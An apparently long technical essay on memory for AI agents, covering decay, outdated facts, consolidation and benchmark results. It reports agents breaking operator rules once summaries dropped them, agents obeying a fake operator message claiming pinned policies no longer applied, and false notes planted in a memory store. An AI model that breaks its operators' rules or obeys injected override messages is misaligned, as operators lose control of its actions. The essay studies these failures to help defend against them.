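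Importance scores don't necessarily help. FadeMem would give the allergy note a low score because the user hasn't been talking about medicine, the agent has never used the note, and the note is old. All three signals estimate p, the probability that the note will be needed. None of them measures G, how much the note matters when it is needed, and G is the reason to keep this one. With three sessions a day, the allergy matters in about one session out of 2,200. By the p × G rule, the note is worth as much as one the agent uses every session if missing it would be 2,200 times as bad. A severe allergic reaction is easily that much worse than the agent having to ask the user again how she likes her reports formatted.

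Benchmarks can hide the problem in the same way. On a 500-question test that counts every question equally, forgetting the allergy lowers the score by 0.2 percentage points.

Bhandari and colleagues' system gives each memory its own decay rate. The idea comes from western scrub jays, which go back for stored worms while the worms are fresh and for peanuts once the worms have rotted. A language model labels each new memory and estimates its perishability, π, and its useful horizon, τ. The memory's weight then falls with its age, t, as exp(−πt/τ). With a horizon of 90 days, a stable fact with π = 0.05 still has a weight of 0.67 after two years, while an ephemeral one with π = 0.9 has a weight of 0.0007.

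How long a memory lasts then depends on its label. When the language model is unavailable or returns unusable output, the system labels memories by keyword, and the word "today" marks a memory as ephemeral. "I found out today that I'm allergic to penicillin" could therefore decay at the fast rate. Bhandari and colleagues warn that their system could silently drop medical, financial or safety information in this way, and they recommend an explicit retention policy for sensitive types of memory.

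A policy for protecting important memories can be a short list of facts exempt from decay, such as allergies, legal restrictions and standing safety instructions. A fact belongs on the list if it changes slowly and forgetting it could do serious harm. Each listed fact should have a review date instead of an expiry date, since many people lose a penicillin allergy over the years. The list will miss some important facts, because someone or something still has to recognise them when they come up. The designer should therefore be able to undo whatever happens to the other notes by default.

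### Lowering a note's rank or deleting it

LiCoMemory, by Huang and colleagues, and a framework proposed by Lam and colleagues use the same decay function differently. LiCoMemory uses it only to reorder search results, and the old facts stay in the store. Lam and colleagues' framework, which they present without experiments, prunes or archives anything whose weight falls below a threshold.

Reordering is safer because a designer who picked a bad η can change it and get the old notes back. It also lets the designer test a deletion rule before using it. The system can mark the notes the rule would delete, keep them for a few months, and record how often a search without decay returns a useful one.

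But steep decay can make a stored memory effectively inaccessible (*Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning*, 2026), because the note ranks too low for the agent to see it. LiCoMemory multiplies each result's relevance by its decay weight, and sets η to the median age of the results for that query. If the user's question about antibiotics brings up only notes from two years ago, the allergy note gets a weight of 0.37, about the same as the others, so the order depends on relevance. If most of the results are pharmacy messages from five days ago, then with κ = 0.5 the allergy note's weight is less than one in 100,000. A minimum weight of, say, 0.3 would let a highly relevant old note still outrank a vaguely relevant new one.

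Some systems have intermediate stages. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* moves memories through active, warm, cold and archived stages before treating them as forgotten. *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* shortens them in steps, from the full record to a summary, then a gist, then a "tombstone", which records only that a memory existed. Shortening makes sense for a long account of a meeting but works poorly for the allergy note, which is already one line. A gist such as "reacts badly to an antibiotic" omits the name of the drug, which the clinic needs. The agent can instead keep the whole line in an archive and search it whenever a task involves medicine, which uses almost no storage or compute.

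The assistant should delete a note, not just lower its rank, when keeping the information is itself the problem. A one-time passcode, for example, has no value after use and can only do harm if it leaks. The assistant should also delete sensitive details that have served their purpose and anything the user has asked it to forget.

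## Replacing facts and instructions that no longer hold

A memory's age is a poor guide to whether it is still true. A birthday recorded ten years ago is still right, while the name of someone's employer can be wrong a day after the agent records it. The tianpan.co engineering blog post *Your Agent's Memory Needs a Garbage Collector* points out that a 30-day expiry rule deletes a correct description of how a team deploys its software and keeps a three-week-old description of a database that changed yesterday.

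Changing the expiry time only trades the error of keeping false facts against the error of deleting true ones. A fact becomes false because something in the world changes, so the agent has to notice when news of the change conflicts with the old memory, decide which one holds, and deal with the one that doesn't.

### Noticing a conflict

The usual method is to search the store for memories similar to each new statement and have a language model compare them with the statement. In FadeMem, Wei and colleagues have the model decide whether two memories are compatible, whether they contradict each other, or whether one includes the other. If they contradict each other, the system weakens the older one.

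Replacing an old statement with a new one only works if the system can tell that both are about the same thing. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) covers 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for. On the 468 facts kept for testing, a similarity search for the current value ranked an outdated one first 53% of the time, because both versions match the question about equally well.

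Overwriting the old version did much better as long as every statement repeated the person's full name. In that case, a system that matched names exactly ranked the current value first 97.2% of the time. Its score fell to 16.9% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". The score for matching by similarity fell from 85.9% to 51.3%. A system with a list of alternative names scored 77.6%, about five points below one with perfect matching.

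A system that matches memories too freely will retire some that still hold. In a test in *TASK Memory* (2026), a system that matched memories only by their address in the store wrongly retired 47% of them when they all concerned the same subject. Mem0's *Memory eviction and forgetting in AI agents* gives the example that "I'm in Berlin this week" doesn't replace "lives in Lisbon".

People also often reveal a change without stating it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark implies that an earlier one no longer holds, with up to 150,000 tokens of conversation around them. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. *STALE* tests each scenario with a direct question about the old fact, a request that wrongly assumes it is still true, and an ordinary task that depends on it, such as planning the week's commute.

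The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. Gemini's results varied widely with the type of question:

| What the later remark changes | Direct question | Request that assumes the old fact | Ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same attribute (a new lease in another city) | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| A related attribute (a broken leg, and so the commute) | 69% | 14% | 55% |

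So a model that can identify a fact as outdated may still answer as if it were current when a user assumes it is. Both models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Adding a memory system didn't solve the problem. When the new evidence arrived, LightMem, the best of the five existing systems tested, had the old entry in its top three search results in 60.5% of cases, but it flagged only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. Chao and colleagues' prototype, CUPMem, also looks for memories that a change might affect indirectly. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with large gains on both direct questions and requests that assumed the old fact. But on ordinary tasks it scored only 32% and 43%.

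Some of the benchmark's conflicts are debatable. In one, a user has got used to life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The benchmark counts this as evidence that the user has left Portland, but the user could be on holiday. An agent that marked the Portland address as outdated on this evidence would be making the Berlin mistake.

A company can change its payment system without anyone telling the agent, and a check that runs only when new statements arrive will miss the change. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) argues that the agent then has to test the memory against the live system before using it. Each check uses resources, so the agent should check most carefully before actions it can't undo, such as sending a payment.

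### Deciding which statement holds

When someone changes jobs, the newest statement is usually right, but not every conflict is an update. *MemConflict* (2026) separates true updates from incompatible claims and from preferences that depend on a condition. If a user wants short answers at work and long ones at home, the system should store both preferences with their conditions.

If two claims are incompatible and nothing favours either, the system should record that the question is unresolved. *MoM* (2026) describes a test with 140 cases in which two reports put the same object in different places and a later check settled the question. Before the check, a store that always keeps the latest report could only be right by luck. A store that kept all the text detected the conflict 96.4% of the time, but answered only 57.1% of questions correctly after the check. When the system marked the conflict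 as unresolved and then explicitly resolved it, accuracy was 97.9%.

Replacement rules can also fail when an old fact becomes true again. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) describes a rule that sorts statements by date and ignores exact repeats. If someone leaves a job, takes another and then returns to the first, the rule ignores the latest statement as a duplicate and reports the second job as current.

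### One change of employer in three designs

Suppose a user told her assistant in May 2024 that she had just started at Northgate Bank. On Friday 6 February 2026, she writes, "First week at Calder Energy done." In December, she needs to name her current employer on a mortgage form and her 2025 employer on a tax return.

| Design | What the store holds | Current employer | Employer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
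| Overwrite | Calder Energy | Calder Energy | Unknown, or wrongly Calder Energy |
| Mark as superseded, with dates | Northgate from May 2024 to about January 2026; Calder from 2 February 2026 | Calder Energy | Northgate Bank |
| Keep both and resolve at retrieval | Two separate statements with the dates she made them | Calder Energy, if the search returns that statement and the model can tell it is newer | Northgate Bank, if the search returns that statement and the model can work out the dates |

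Overwriting removes the old fact so it can't mislead the agent, but the agent then has to go back to the transcript to answer the tax question. Overwriting also makes a mistaken update hard to reverse. If she was writing about her husband's first week, the assistant has replaced the right employer with the wrong one.

Overwriting can also fail when the agent rewrites its own short set of notes. In *Supersede* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly answered 92% of questions about updated facts when it had the full conversation, but 77% when it worked from notes it had maintained. In most of the errors, the agent had dropped the relevant fact when compressing its notes or had failed to overwrite the old one.

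The dated design answers both questions, but some dates may be inexact. The system learned about the new job on 6 February, although the job began on the 2nd. She never said when she left Northgate, so the store should mark the end date of that job as an estimate. The search also has to use the dates. Graphiti, a graph-based memory system, marks old facts as invalid, but Murshed found that its default search ignores those marks.

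Keeping both the old and new statements is easiest when writing but leaves the most work for later. In Murshed's test, reordering search results by date put the current fact first 92.5% of the time, but an outdated version was still in the top five for 97.4% of questions. One of the two models that read the results answered worse than it had with the original order. In another comparison, a store that removed old versions and one that kept everything returned the same top result for every question. Yet without dates in the text, accuracy differed between the stores by 29.5 percentage points for one model and 65.6 for the other. A designer who keeps both facts should at least show the model their dates, and preferably leave out superseded facts when the question is about the present.

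In all three designs, the assistant may also have notes that depended on the old job, such as a commute to Northgate's office. Lineage lets the system find these notes. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) found, on 462 questions, that accuracy was 90.7% when only the original fact was corrected and 99.6% when the outdated conclusion drawn from it was also removed.

### When old memories are worse than none

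The 0.21 and 0.31 that Bronsdon reports come from *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). In the main test, an agent learned which tool worked for each kind of task, and then the correct tool changed without notice. The researchers ran this test 50 times with 160 tasks per run, using deterministic programs to keep a language model's random variation out of the results. They repeated it with real data files and ran separate tests on changed preferences and on MemoryAgentBench, a published benchmark. The table shows the share of tasks or questions the agent got right, measured after the reversal in the first three rows.

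| Test | Add only | Latest entry wins | No memory | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed tools, simulated | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.309 | 0.950 |
| Changed tools, real files | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.298 | 0.950 |
| Changed preferences | 0.138 | Not reported | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| MemoryAgentBench, single facts | 0.583 | 0.890 | Not reported | 0.890 |

Letting the latest entry override older ones didn't help with the tools because that system saved only successes. The agent kept following the old memory to a tool that no longer worked, so it rarely had a new success to replace that memory. On MemoryAgentBench, where each new fact appears in plain text, the same policy did as well as revocation.

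Revocation moves a memory to an archive when later results conflict with it too often. The system counts the results that support the memory (s) and those that conflict with it (f), and estimates its reliability as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). It revokes the memory if this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five results. A memory with 20 supporting results would need 49 conflicting ones to be revoked this way. The system therefore also revokes a memory if fewer than 34% of recent results support it.

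Zhou and colleagues also find that memory does more harm than good when ξη > b, where ξ is the probability that the agent retrieves an outdated memory, η is the probability that it then follows that memory, and b is the benefit from memories that are still correct. If an agent retrieves an old fact half the time and then follows it 60% of the time, it loses 30 points of accuracy, so memory helps overall only if the correct memories add more than 30 points.

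The 0.950 success rate depends on every memory having a clean label for what it is about, which ordinary conversation doesn't supply. Success fell to 0.040 on questions that required combining several facts. In the preference test, revocation prevented the damage, but over the whole run the agent did no better than one without memory.

Outdated memories can do similar harm when a language model makes the decisions. *When Memory Lies* (2026) tested agents that navigate from images and remember where things are. With GPT-4o, the agents' success rate fell from 28.8% with no memory to 14.4% with outdated memories, and their death rate rose from 28.0% to 74.4%.

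### When the agent drops the wrong fact

Vinayaka tested what happens when memories are removed based on wrong judgments about which are out of date. The benchmark had 530 questions, each with about ten candidate memories and correct labels for which were current. Using these labels to drop outdated memories raised accuracy from 60.0% to 77.5% for GPT-4o-mini, from 55.8% to 76.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 58.3% to 81.7% for a larger Claude Sonnet model.

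Vinayaka then replaced a growing share of the labels with wrong ones, on a subset of 204 questions. With perfect labels, dropping memories raised the three models' scores by 19 to 23 percentage points compared with showing them everything. With half the labels marked for replacement, it lowered their scores by about 18 points. The break-even point was between 67% and 76% label accuracy, depending on the model. Real systems don't make mistakes at random, so designers can't rely on this range as a threshold.

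Removing current facts by mistake did more harm than leaving outdated ones in. In a test with Haiku at a 20% error rate, filtering still gained 18 points when the errors left outdated facts in, but only about 5 when they removed current ones. At a 40% error rate, filtering gained about 11 points when outdated facts were left in and lost about 3 when current ones were removed.

Keeping every memory and labelling each one as current or outdated wasn't safe either. With GPT-4o-mini, this gained 16 points when the labels were right and lost 12 at the highest error rate, because the model followed the wrong labels. A designer should therefore test a filter on questions like the ones its users will ask. Using such a test to decide whether to filter gave 65.5% accuracy across all error rates, compared with 64.1% for always filtering and 56.9% for never filtering.

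An archive makes these errors repairable but doesn't prevent them. If the agent wrongly archives the user's real employer, the mortgage form will still be wrong. The agent should at least search the archive when it finds no current answer.

### Where to use a language model

A system can call a language model when it first stores a fact, when someone changes a fact, or not at all. Yang (2026), in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, compared thirteen configurations on 385 difficult cases of replacing and deleting facts. A case counted as passed if the ten top search results contained the right text and none of the forbidden text. Results for two of the systems, Lethe and Mem0, show the main differences:

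| Type of case | Lethe, no model | Lethe, model at change | Mem0, no model | Mem0, model at storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact in different words | 82% | 82% | 82% | 0% |
| Series of dated changes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Repeated replacement | 92% | 92% | 92% | 10% |
| Identifier written differently | 5% | 92% | 47% | 100% |
| Name in another script | 0% | 100% | 55% | 100% |
| Two facts in one sentence | 0% | 78% | 0% | 0% |

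Calling a model when information changed raised Lethe's overall score from 63.4% to 91.7%, but did not improve results on plain replacements. It helped the system recognise the same person or account under another name, and edit one fact without losing another in the same note. For example, if a note reads "works at Northgate and lives in Leeds", a new job should change only the employer.

Lethe is Yang's own system, but a similar addition to LangGraph's store raised that framework's score from 62.9% to 93.2%. The tests also specified which fact each system should replace, so they didn't measure whether a system notices a change by itself. Mem0 scored low partly because of the scoring method, which fails a system whenever the old fact appears in the results, even if the system keeps that fact deliberately.

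### Mem0's move to add-only storage

Mem0 makes memory software that developers build into their agents. Its earlier design used one model call to extract facts and another to compare them with the store and add, update or delete entries. *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (April 2026) describes its replacement, a single call that only adds entries. The company says the comparison was slow and sometimes erased details that mattered later. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, keeping both facts lets the agent interpret "your old neighborhood".

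This is the keep-both design from the employer example. Mem0 reports that its LongMemEval score rose from 79.5 to 93.6 for updated facts and from 51.1 to 97.0 for questions about time. The same release also improved search and began storing the agent's own statements, so add-only storage may not account for all of the gains. Mem0 also reports results on BEAM, a benchmark with histories of a million tokens, where its lowest score in ten categories was 35.7, for resolving contradictions.

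Vinayaka found a similar pattern in a small test of Mem0. Mem0 answered 94.1% of questions about the past correctly, 58.8% when a newer fact had replaced an older one, and 23.5% when a value had changed and then changed back. There were only 17 questions of each type, so these percentages are imprecise.

According to Mem0's migration guide, the number of memories will keep growing, and developers who want a limit have to set expiry dates or call the deletion function. *Memory eviction and forgetting in AI agents*, on the company's blog, still describes the older design, in which a new fact can delete one that it contradicts. Mem0 now keeps both facts, so a developer who relied on that page would wrongly expect it to remove contradictions.

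### Instructions that have gone out of date

An outdated fact usually leads to a wrong answer that someone may notice, but an outdated instruction can leave no visible sign. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. Much of the most useful material on AI and education then began to appear as preprints and reports from AI companies. For months the tool left this material out, as instructed, and showed no error. Colleagues kept emailing papers that it should have found, and eventually Illingworth read the memory file and found the instruction.

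No conflict detector would have caught this, because Illingworth never said anything that contradicted the rule. The rule became outdated because publishing habits in the field had changed. Software workarounds become outdated in the same way. According to tianpan.co (2026), when engineers fix a bug, they add a test and close the ticket, but nobody asks which agents have memorised a way around it.

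Agents are also unlikely to find such rules themselves. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) cites a finding that agents with a limited number of checks mostly check memories that support their existing plan. They check a memory that states a constraint relevant to the decision far less often than the same memory with the constraint removed. A designer can reserve one check for the constraint.

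### Review dates and asking the user

Each standing instruction should include its author, date and reason. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) likewise recommends recording whether a page is approved documentation or agent-generated. A reviewer can test an instruction against a reason such as "I only want reliable findings". If a particular event would make the instruction obsolete, as a bug fix does for a workaround, the instruction should name that event too.

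An instruction also needs a review date. If nobody responds to the review, a restriction such as "never email clients without my approval" should stay in force until someone removes it, but a permission such as "merge small changes without asking" should lapse, because the agent can ask for it again.

The review works best if it includes what the rule has excluded. An agent that logs its exclusions can report, for example, that "peer-reviewed only" removed 140 items since the last review, and list a few of them. The user can then see whether the rule is removing things they want, which they couldn't tell from the line in the file. Someone should read the file itself, because asking the tool to describe its own rules is less dependable. Illingworth writes that asking would not have turned up the forgotten line.

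The best time to ask whether a fact still holds is when the answer matters. The assistant can recommend lunch near Calder's office without checking whether the user still works there, because a mistake does little harm and she'll correct it. Before submitting a mortgage application, it should ask, "Are you still at Calder Energy?" It should ask even if her request assumes she still works there, since people can forget what has changed when they phrase a request, and models tend to accept the assumption.

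## Merging notes without losing what matters

An agent that writes a note whenever something seems important ends up with several notes about the same thing, even if none of them is out of date. Suppose a bookkeeping assistant has these three from one month:

- "Invoices go to Dana for approval."
- "Dana approves anything over £500."
- "Don't pay suppliers until Dana has replied."

If the assistant finds only the first note, it will bother Dana about a £12 invoice, and if it finds only the second, it may not know that payment has to wait. Consolidation should merge all three notes into one that covers everything in them.

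### A consolidation pass, step by step

The program that merges notes is usually a language model with its own instructions, and it runs between sessions, when no user is waiting. It first reads the notes and the transcripts of recent sessions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), which announced the company's consolidation feature, points out that reading many sessions together reveals patterns a single agent can't see, such as a recurring mistake or a preference a whole team shares.

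Next, the program checks each note against the transcript. For the bookkeeping assistant, it might find that the user wrote, "Anything over £500 needs Dana's OK before it goes out," which means the first note was too broad. The program should do this check before merging any notes, because three notes that repeat one misreading look like three pieces of evidence once combined.

The program can then write the merged note: "Dana must approve invoices over £500 before payment (user, 9 March)." Details such as which supplier prompted the remark move to a lower layer, which can be a linked page or just the transcript. Preloaded memory, the top layer, may need only a pointer to the page on payments. 机器之心 reports that much of the work at this layer is keeping it small. Claude Code's documentation warns that the model follows an instruction file less reliably as the file gets longer, so each line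 added to preloaded memory can make the model less likely to follow the lines already there.

### The comparison with sleep

Anthropic's name for this process, dreaming, comes from research on human memory. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain has complementary learning systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, while the neocortex, which holds general knowledge, learns slowly. During sleep and quiet rest, the hippocampus replays recent experiences and the neocortex gradually absorbs them. Learning slowly is useful because a network that learned each new fact at full speed would overwrite older ones stored in the same connections.

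A folder of text files doesn't have that problem, because adding a page about Dana doesn't change the page about payroll. Unlike a sleeping person, the agent also has a word-for-word record to check its notes against. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* therefore uses the comparison to explain the design, without experimental evidence that agents remember as brains do. Some readers dislike the name. *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*, a set of published notes on the feature, quotes a description of it from the discussion site Hacker News as "writing notes into an .md file to be re-injected into context later".

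Research on reconsolidation is more useful for thinking about the risks. In 2000, Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux trained rats to fear a tone, played it again a day later, and then injected the amygdala with a drug that blocks protein production. The rats lost much of their fear. The drug didn't have this effect on rats that hadn't heard the tone again, so recalling the memory had apparently made it open to change. An agent can read a note without changing it, but a program that rewrites all the agent's notes every night risks introducing errors into each one every time.

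### Doing the work before the question arrives

Consolidation uses computing time now to save it later. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) measured this tradeoff using math problems split into background and question. The model read the background first and wrote down inferences that might be useful, then received the question.

With this preparation, models could reach the same accuracy with about a fifth of the tokens at question time. The offline work also uses tokens, so it makes most sense when several questions share the same background. With ten such questions, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming a token generated while a user waits costs ten times as much as one generated offline.

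Preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the background. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had plenty of tokens to use at question time, though, they did slightly better without it, and giving them five sets of prepared inferences generally worked better than giving them ten. Lin and colleagues suspect that irrelevant material distracted the models. These are older models solving short problems, so the ratios won't carry over to an agent's notes, but writing a page about something nobody will ask about is still wasteful.

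### The wrong side of Mt. Moon

Anthropic's clearest example of a corrected note comes from the *Pokémon Red* experiments. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. Dropping off a one-way ledge near the entrance puts the player back on the road they came from.

Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center, a building where players heal their team, as its landmark. The building is west of Mt. Moon, but Claude's notes placed it to the east. When Claude left the building, it believed it had crossed the mountain and marked Mt. Moon as done. A few steps later it fell off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude explained the fall away by deciding it had walked too far west.

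Anthropic then ran a consolidation pass on the folder, which compared this note with the transcripts and corrected the mistake in it. Claude went back through the mountain with the corrected folder and reached the next city, Cerulean, at action 1,935. With the uncorrected folder, it fell off the ledge three times, wrote that it should stop looping, and retreated to an earlier town. According to *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*, a run with no memory didn't get past the mountain either, so the corrected note apparently did more than undo the harm of the wrong one.

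This demonstration covers one error, with one reported run for each condition. It also depended on the transcript containing better evidence than the note. A transcript includes what the game displayed, but also Claude's announcement that the mountain was behind it. A program that gives both equal weight could use the agent's earlier mistake to "confirm" a false note. It should check notes against what the user wrote and what the tools returned, and check the agent's statements in the same way. Even then, it can only establish what the user said, so if the user was wrong about Dana's £500 limit, the check won't catch the error.

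### A wiki built over 128 sessions

In a larger test, Anthropic had agents running Claude Opus 5 build a wiki from the internal documents of Stainless, a software company it had bought in May. There were about 350,000 files, totaling 420 million tokens. Each session continued from the last, using a shared log. The agents wrote and corrected pages, merged duplicates and compared statements with the source files. After 128 sessions, the wiki had 222 pages and 12,893 links.

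Anthropic then asked 25 questions about the company and scored the answers against a list of criteria.

| What the model could use | Share of criteria met with the smallest wiki (2 sessions) | With the largest wiki (128 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki only | 13% | 48% |
| Wiki and search | 54% | 61% |
| Search only | 53% (no wiki) | 53% (no wiki) |

The wiki alone improved a great deal but never did as well as an ordinary search of the files. It was useful alongside search, because the model could use it to see what existed and where to look. The wiki and search together scored eight points higher than search alone and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. Full marks on two more questions would add roughly eight points, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

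Building the wiki also took a lot of work. If each of the 128 sessions used a million tokens, it would take 6,400 questions for the token savings alone to offset the tokens spent building it. A company whose staff consult the wiki every day might reach that number, but a single user with a personal assistant probably wouldn't.

Tests on legal documents suggest that a wiki is more worth building when answers draw on several files. One test had 24 questions about company acquisitions, and more than half required information from several files. Claude scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. In another task, most of the points Claude needed were in single documents that search could find, and the wiki made no clear difference.

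In a third task, the agents turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a 68-page wiki of 203 kilobytes, 1.77 times the size of its sources. 机器之心 compares it to the map in Jorge Luis Borges's story that is as large as the empire it depicts. Such a wiki takes longer to read than the originals and adds another layer in which errors can appear. Comparing the two sizes is an easy check to automate.

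A fourth task shows how merging can lose facts. Several agents summarised contract terms in one shared table in a wiki, and they overwrote each other's work. Briefs written from that wiki covered only 41 of the 57 facts on the scoring list. Anthropic had Claude examine the failures, revise the instructions for building the wiki and build it again. Under the new instructions, each contract had its own page, written by a single agent, with the terms quoted directly. Briefs from the new wiki covered all 57 facts. Claude revised the instructions after seeing what went wrong on this task, so they may not work as well on other contracts. But the changes are sensible, and two of the three reduce merging and rewording.

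### Reviewing the output before the agent uses it

Anthropic has offered dreaming to developers as a research preview on its hosted agent service since May 2026. According to *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*, a job takes one memory store and one to 100 transcripts as input, and runs for minutes to a few hours. Developers can add up to 4,096 characters of instructions, such as a request to focus on coding style and ignore one-off debugging notes.

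The job never changes the original store. It writes its results to a new one, which the developer can attach to future sessions or discard. If the job fails or somebody cancels it, the new store keeps whatever the job had written, so developers should confirm that the job finished before using the result. Anthropic also lets developers skip the review and have dreaming update memory automatically.

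Some evidence suggests that the review matters. theahura found little benefit in mining transcripts automatically to improve an agent's context unless a person was involved. By contrast, Anthropic's announcement reports that the task completion rate at Harvey, a legal AI company, rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests after it adopted dreaming. The announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or the starting rate, which must have been below 17% for a sixfold rise to be possible.

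Merged notes are hard to review from the new store alone, because the text reads smoothly and nothing marks where a condition was removed. The reviewer should look first at what the merge job removed.

### How a mild preference becomes a rule

Suppose a user is choosing between a 9:10 train and a 10:40 train, and tells the assistant which one she'd take. Her remark could change as follows over a few months:

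| Where it is | Text | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | "I'd probably take the earlier one if the price is about the same." | Nothing |
| Note | Prefers the earlier train if prices are similar | "Probably", and the two departure times |
| Travel page, after one consolidation | Prefers early trains | The condition about price |
| Preloaded memory, after another | Book the earliest train | The fact that it was only a preference |

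In the autumn, the assistant books her on the 5:52 at twice the price. Each rewrite seemed to shorten the previous one reasonably, and a reviewer comparing any two consecutive versions might well have approved the change.

The errors in this example all make a statement broader or stronger. Words such as "probably", "if" and "this time" limit what a statement covers, but they are tempting to cut because the sentence still makes sense without them. A summariser can make these errors just by saving space, even if it has no bias towards strong opinions.

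The agent's own behaviour can then reinforce the result. The agent books early trains, the user puts up with a few of them, and the next consolidation pass finds several transcripts in which she travelled early. If the program counts these as new evidence, the preference looks well established. Lineage helps prevent this by showing that the bookings followed from the note and that all the notes go back to one remark.

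### Safety rules that disappear from summaries

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured what happens when compaction drops a rule about what the agent may do. Compaction happens during a session and consolidation between sessions, but in both a model shortens text and decides what future work will need.

Each test began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of harmless work, the system compacted the history, and a user then asked for something the rule prohibited. A program checked the agent's action directly, for example by looking at the recipient's address. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each attempted nine such tasks three times per condition.

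| Condition | Violations across all models | Range between models |
|---|---|---|
| No rule given | 47% | 33–63% |
| Rule still in the context | 0% | 0% |
| Rule given, then history compacted | 30% | 0–59% |
| History compacted, rule kept word for word | 0% | 0% |

(Chen adds that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek's violation rate was 59% after compaction and 37% with no rule. That difference is six episodes out of 27, which could easily be chance.)

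The model GLM-5.1 never broke the rules in a long, uncompacted conversation, so length didn't cause the violations. It broke them 60% of the time when Chen gave it a summary with the rule cut out, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

GLM also had no violations in the main test, where it worked from its own summaries, which usually kept the rule. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it committed violations in 53% of cases, so the main test is weak evidence that GLM is particularly obedient. A developer who tests only the model that acts, and then uses a cheaper one for summarising, could miss the problem.

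Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as writing emails only in English or keeping purchases under $100, and by 6 points for general safety norms. No model disclosed a customer's social security number after compaction, presumably because they had all learned not to in training. So the rules most at risk are those that appear only in the text being summarised. Standard safety tests mostly cover general norms, so they won't reveal the loss.

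As the word limit for summaries fell from 300 to 15, the share that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Chen deliberately used tight limits, and most of the models are small or have since been replaced, so 30% isn't a forecast for a current product. But the rate can be higher in practice. With the summarising component of LangMem, a widely available memory library, violations reached 70% for GLM and 95% for DeepSeek, in 20 runs each.

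After four rounds of compaction, the violation rate rose to 78%, about what we would expect if each round carries the same 31% risk and lost rules never come back. Even a small risk adds up over many rounds. If a nightly pass has a 5% chance of losing a given rule, there is a 64% chance that the rule will be gone after twenty nights.

### Protecting what a summariser would drop

That calculation assumes that every pass works from the previous pass's output. If the program rereads the original material each time, it can restore a condition that an earlier pass dropped. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a wiki design by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that follows this principle. The model maintains a wiki derived from source documents, which remain unchanged and serve as the source of truth. Rereading everything every night would be impractical for an agent with years of history, but each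 note can link to the passage it came from, and the program can reread that passage before changing the note.

Rules need stricter treatment. In the last row of the table above, Chen used what the paper calls constraint pinning. The software keeps each rule in a separate place that the summariser can't edit, puts the exact wording back into the context after every compaction, and checks that it is still there. This took about 47 tokens and didn't make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests with pinned rules, compared with 90% when the rule was just part of the conversation.

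Retaining the start of the conversation also prevented every violation, but the tests always put the rule there. It wouldn't protect a rule that a user gives halfway through a session, such as "don't email clients until I've approved the draft". Pinning protects that rule as long as something recognises it as a rule, but can't protect one that nobody has put into words, such as a habit of caution the agent picked up from several corrections.

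There also needs to be a way to remove a pinned rule, since it will otherwise stay in force after it is no longer needed. This should be done through a settings page or some other route outside the conversation. When Chen inserted a fake operator message saying that the pinned policies no longer applied, agents broke the rules in 17% of cases. Labelling the rules impossible to override only reduced that to 10%.

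For everything else, the designer can compare versions automatically. A short program can list every date, amount and name in the old notes that is missing from the new ones, along with every missing "unless", "until", "only" and "never". Most of these omissions will be harmless, but the missing price condition in the train example would be easy to spot. The designer can also keep a set of questions that must always be answerable from the store, and test each new version against them before adopting it. The comparison should go back several versions, because small changes that look acceptable one at a time can add up to an error like the 5:52 train.

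All of these safeguards except pinning require the operator to keep old material, which makes privacy worse. The transcripts that could correct a note about a restaurant also contain the remark about surgery, and may mention a sister's divorce. A consolidation job that leaves its input untouched creates another copy of whatever it carries over, and the old store remains until someone deletes it.

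One compromise is to attach to each note the sentence that supports it, and delete the transcript after a few consolidation passes. This works for the train preference, where the user's own sentence is enough to show that "book the earliest train" is wrong. It would not have helped at Mt. Moon, because the attached sentence would probably have been Claude's own statement that it had passed the mountain, and the observations that proved otherwise were in parts of the transcript that nobody had a reason to quote. Deleting transcripts early will make some errors permanent, so operators should be most reluctant to do it where a wrong note could cause serious harm.

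## Finding notes that shift the agent's judgment or values

A note can be true, current and correctly merged, and still make the agent behave worse. For example, "Takes the cheapest flight" may describe a user accurately, but if it leads the agent to choose the cheapest backup plan for her clinic's records, the note has caused memory-induced drift.

To find this problem, the designer has to compare what the agent does with and without the note. Checking the note against the transcript won't find it, because the note is accurate. Comparing the agent's behavior can also help expose false notes that an outsider planted in the store, but ordinary use produces plenty of accurate notes that cause the same problem.

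### A trait applied in the wrong place

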